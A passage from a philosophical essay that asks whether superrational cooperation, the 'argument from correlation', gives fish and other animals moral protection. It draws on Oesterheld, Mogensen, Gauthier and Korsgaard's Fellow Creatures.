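The fish suffer equally in all four cases. Making the practice twice as painful would change the recommendation only if the reciprocators who already care about the fish minded it more, or if more reciprocators began to care.

Their concern may also be uneven. Oesterheld notes that people usually favour cats and dogs over pigs and cows. Agents who share this preference would give a dog more protection than a pig that suffers just as much. He also notes that most people would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to help children far away. If reciprocators on distant planets care only about the animals near them, animals on Earth gain nothing from it.

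A compromise gives no weight to the wishes of agents who do not take part. If Alice loves fish but does not cooperate superrationally, her concern for them gets no weight. However, a reciprocator who enjoys watching fish suffer has a claim to some weight. The argument from correlation does not exclude cruel goals, and the pure sadists in Oesterheld's donation game cooperate to produce more torture.

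Mogensen considers a similar proposal from the philosopher Declan Smithies, that Vulcans might matter only because other beings with moral status value them. He replies that it would still be wrong to kill Vulcans for a hamster's sake in a world where no sentient being valued them. The same reply applies to fish. If every reciprocator stopped caring about fish, they would lose all their indirect protection, but their pain would be just as bad for them.

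This protection treats fish much like a painting that other people love, even though fish, unlike the painting, have a stake in the result. It may still protect a great many animals, because the strong concern of only a few reciprocators can outweigh trivial uses of them. How many such reciprocators there are, and how much they care, is an empirical question.

### Caring about the fish itself

An agent can also care about fish directly, if preventing suffering is one of its goals from the start. Oesterheld says that his own values are mostly of this kind. He distinguishes them from kindness that an agent adopts for the sake of some other goal, using two philosophers whom Yudkowsky imagines. One appeals to everyone's good to argue for selfishness, saying that people who try to improve society make everyone miserable. The other argues for altruism but appeals only to the listener's own good,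 saying that generous people end up happier and more successful. The argument from correlation is like the second philosopher's because it relies only on what the agent already wants.

Even when correlation gives someone a reason to spare a fish, it may be the wrong reason. The woman who spared fish because a stronger mind might torture her had no concern for them. Critics make a similar complaint about Gauthier. If an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun, Gauthier can say that the egoist broke an agreement it would have been in his interest to make. This treats the beating as a complicated failure to serve one's own interests, like a bad investment, and makes the man's injuries secondary.

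An agent that cares directly about fish avoids this complaint, but cooperation may lead it to do less for the fish nearest to it. In Oesterheld's opening example, an agent that wants only to reduce suffering passes up a last small reduction to produce far more of what others value. If that reduction would have relieved one fish's pain, the fish goes on suffering. The agent accepts this because agents like the art lover become more likely to relieve much greater suffering elsewhere. Animals as a whole may gain from the exchange, but the fish left in pain does not.

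Someone can accept all of this and say that reciprocity was only meant to be part of morality. *Fellow Creatures* offers a model of this position. Korsgaard thinks that people make two claims about themselves. As autonomous beings, they claim the standing to make laws for themselves and each other, which commits them to reciprocal relations with other autonomous beings. As beings for whom things can be good or bad, they take what is good for them to be worth pursuing absolutely, which commits them to treating the good of every sentient animal in the same way. The second commitment covers the fish, whether or not it can make choices.

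The second commitment does not follow from the argument from correlation, so a reciprocator cannot simply add it. Korsgaard's reciprocity is a moral relation between lawmakers, not a means to an agent's existing goals. Drescher hoped to derive something like ethics from an agent's choices, but if ethics has two sources, he could derive at most one part of it that way. The two parts can also conflict. If an experiment on fish would greatly help another reciprocator, the argument from correlation may support doing it, while concern for the fish counts against it. An agent that cares about both has to decide how much the fish's pain matters to it before it can choose what to do.
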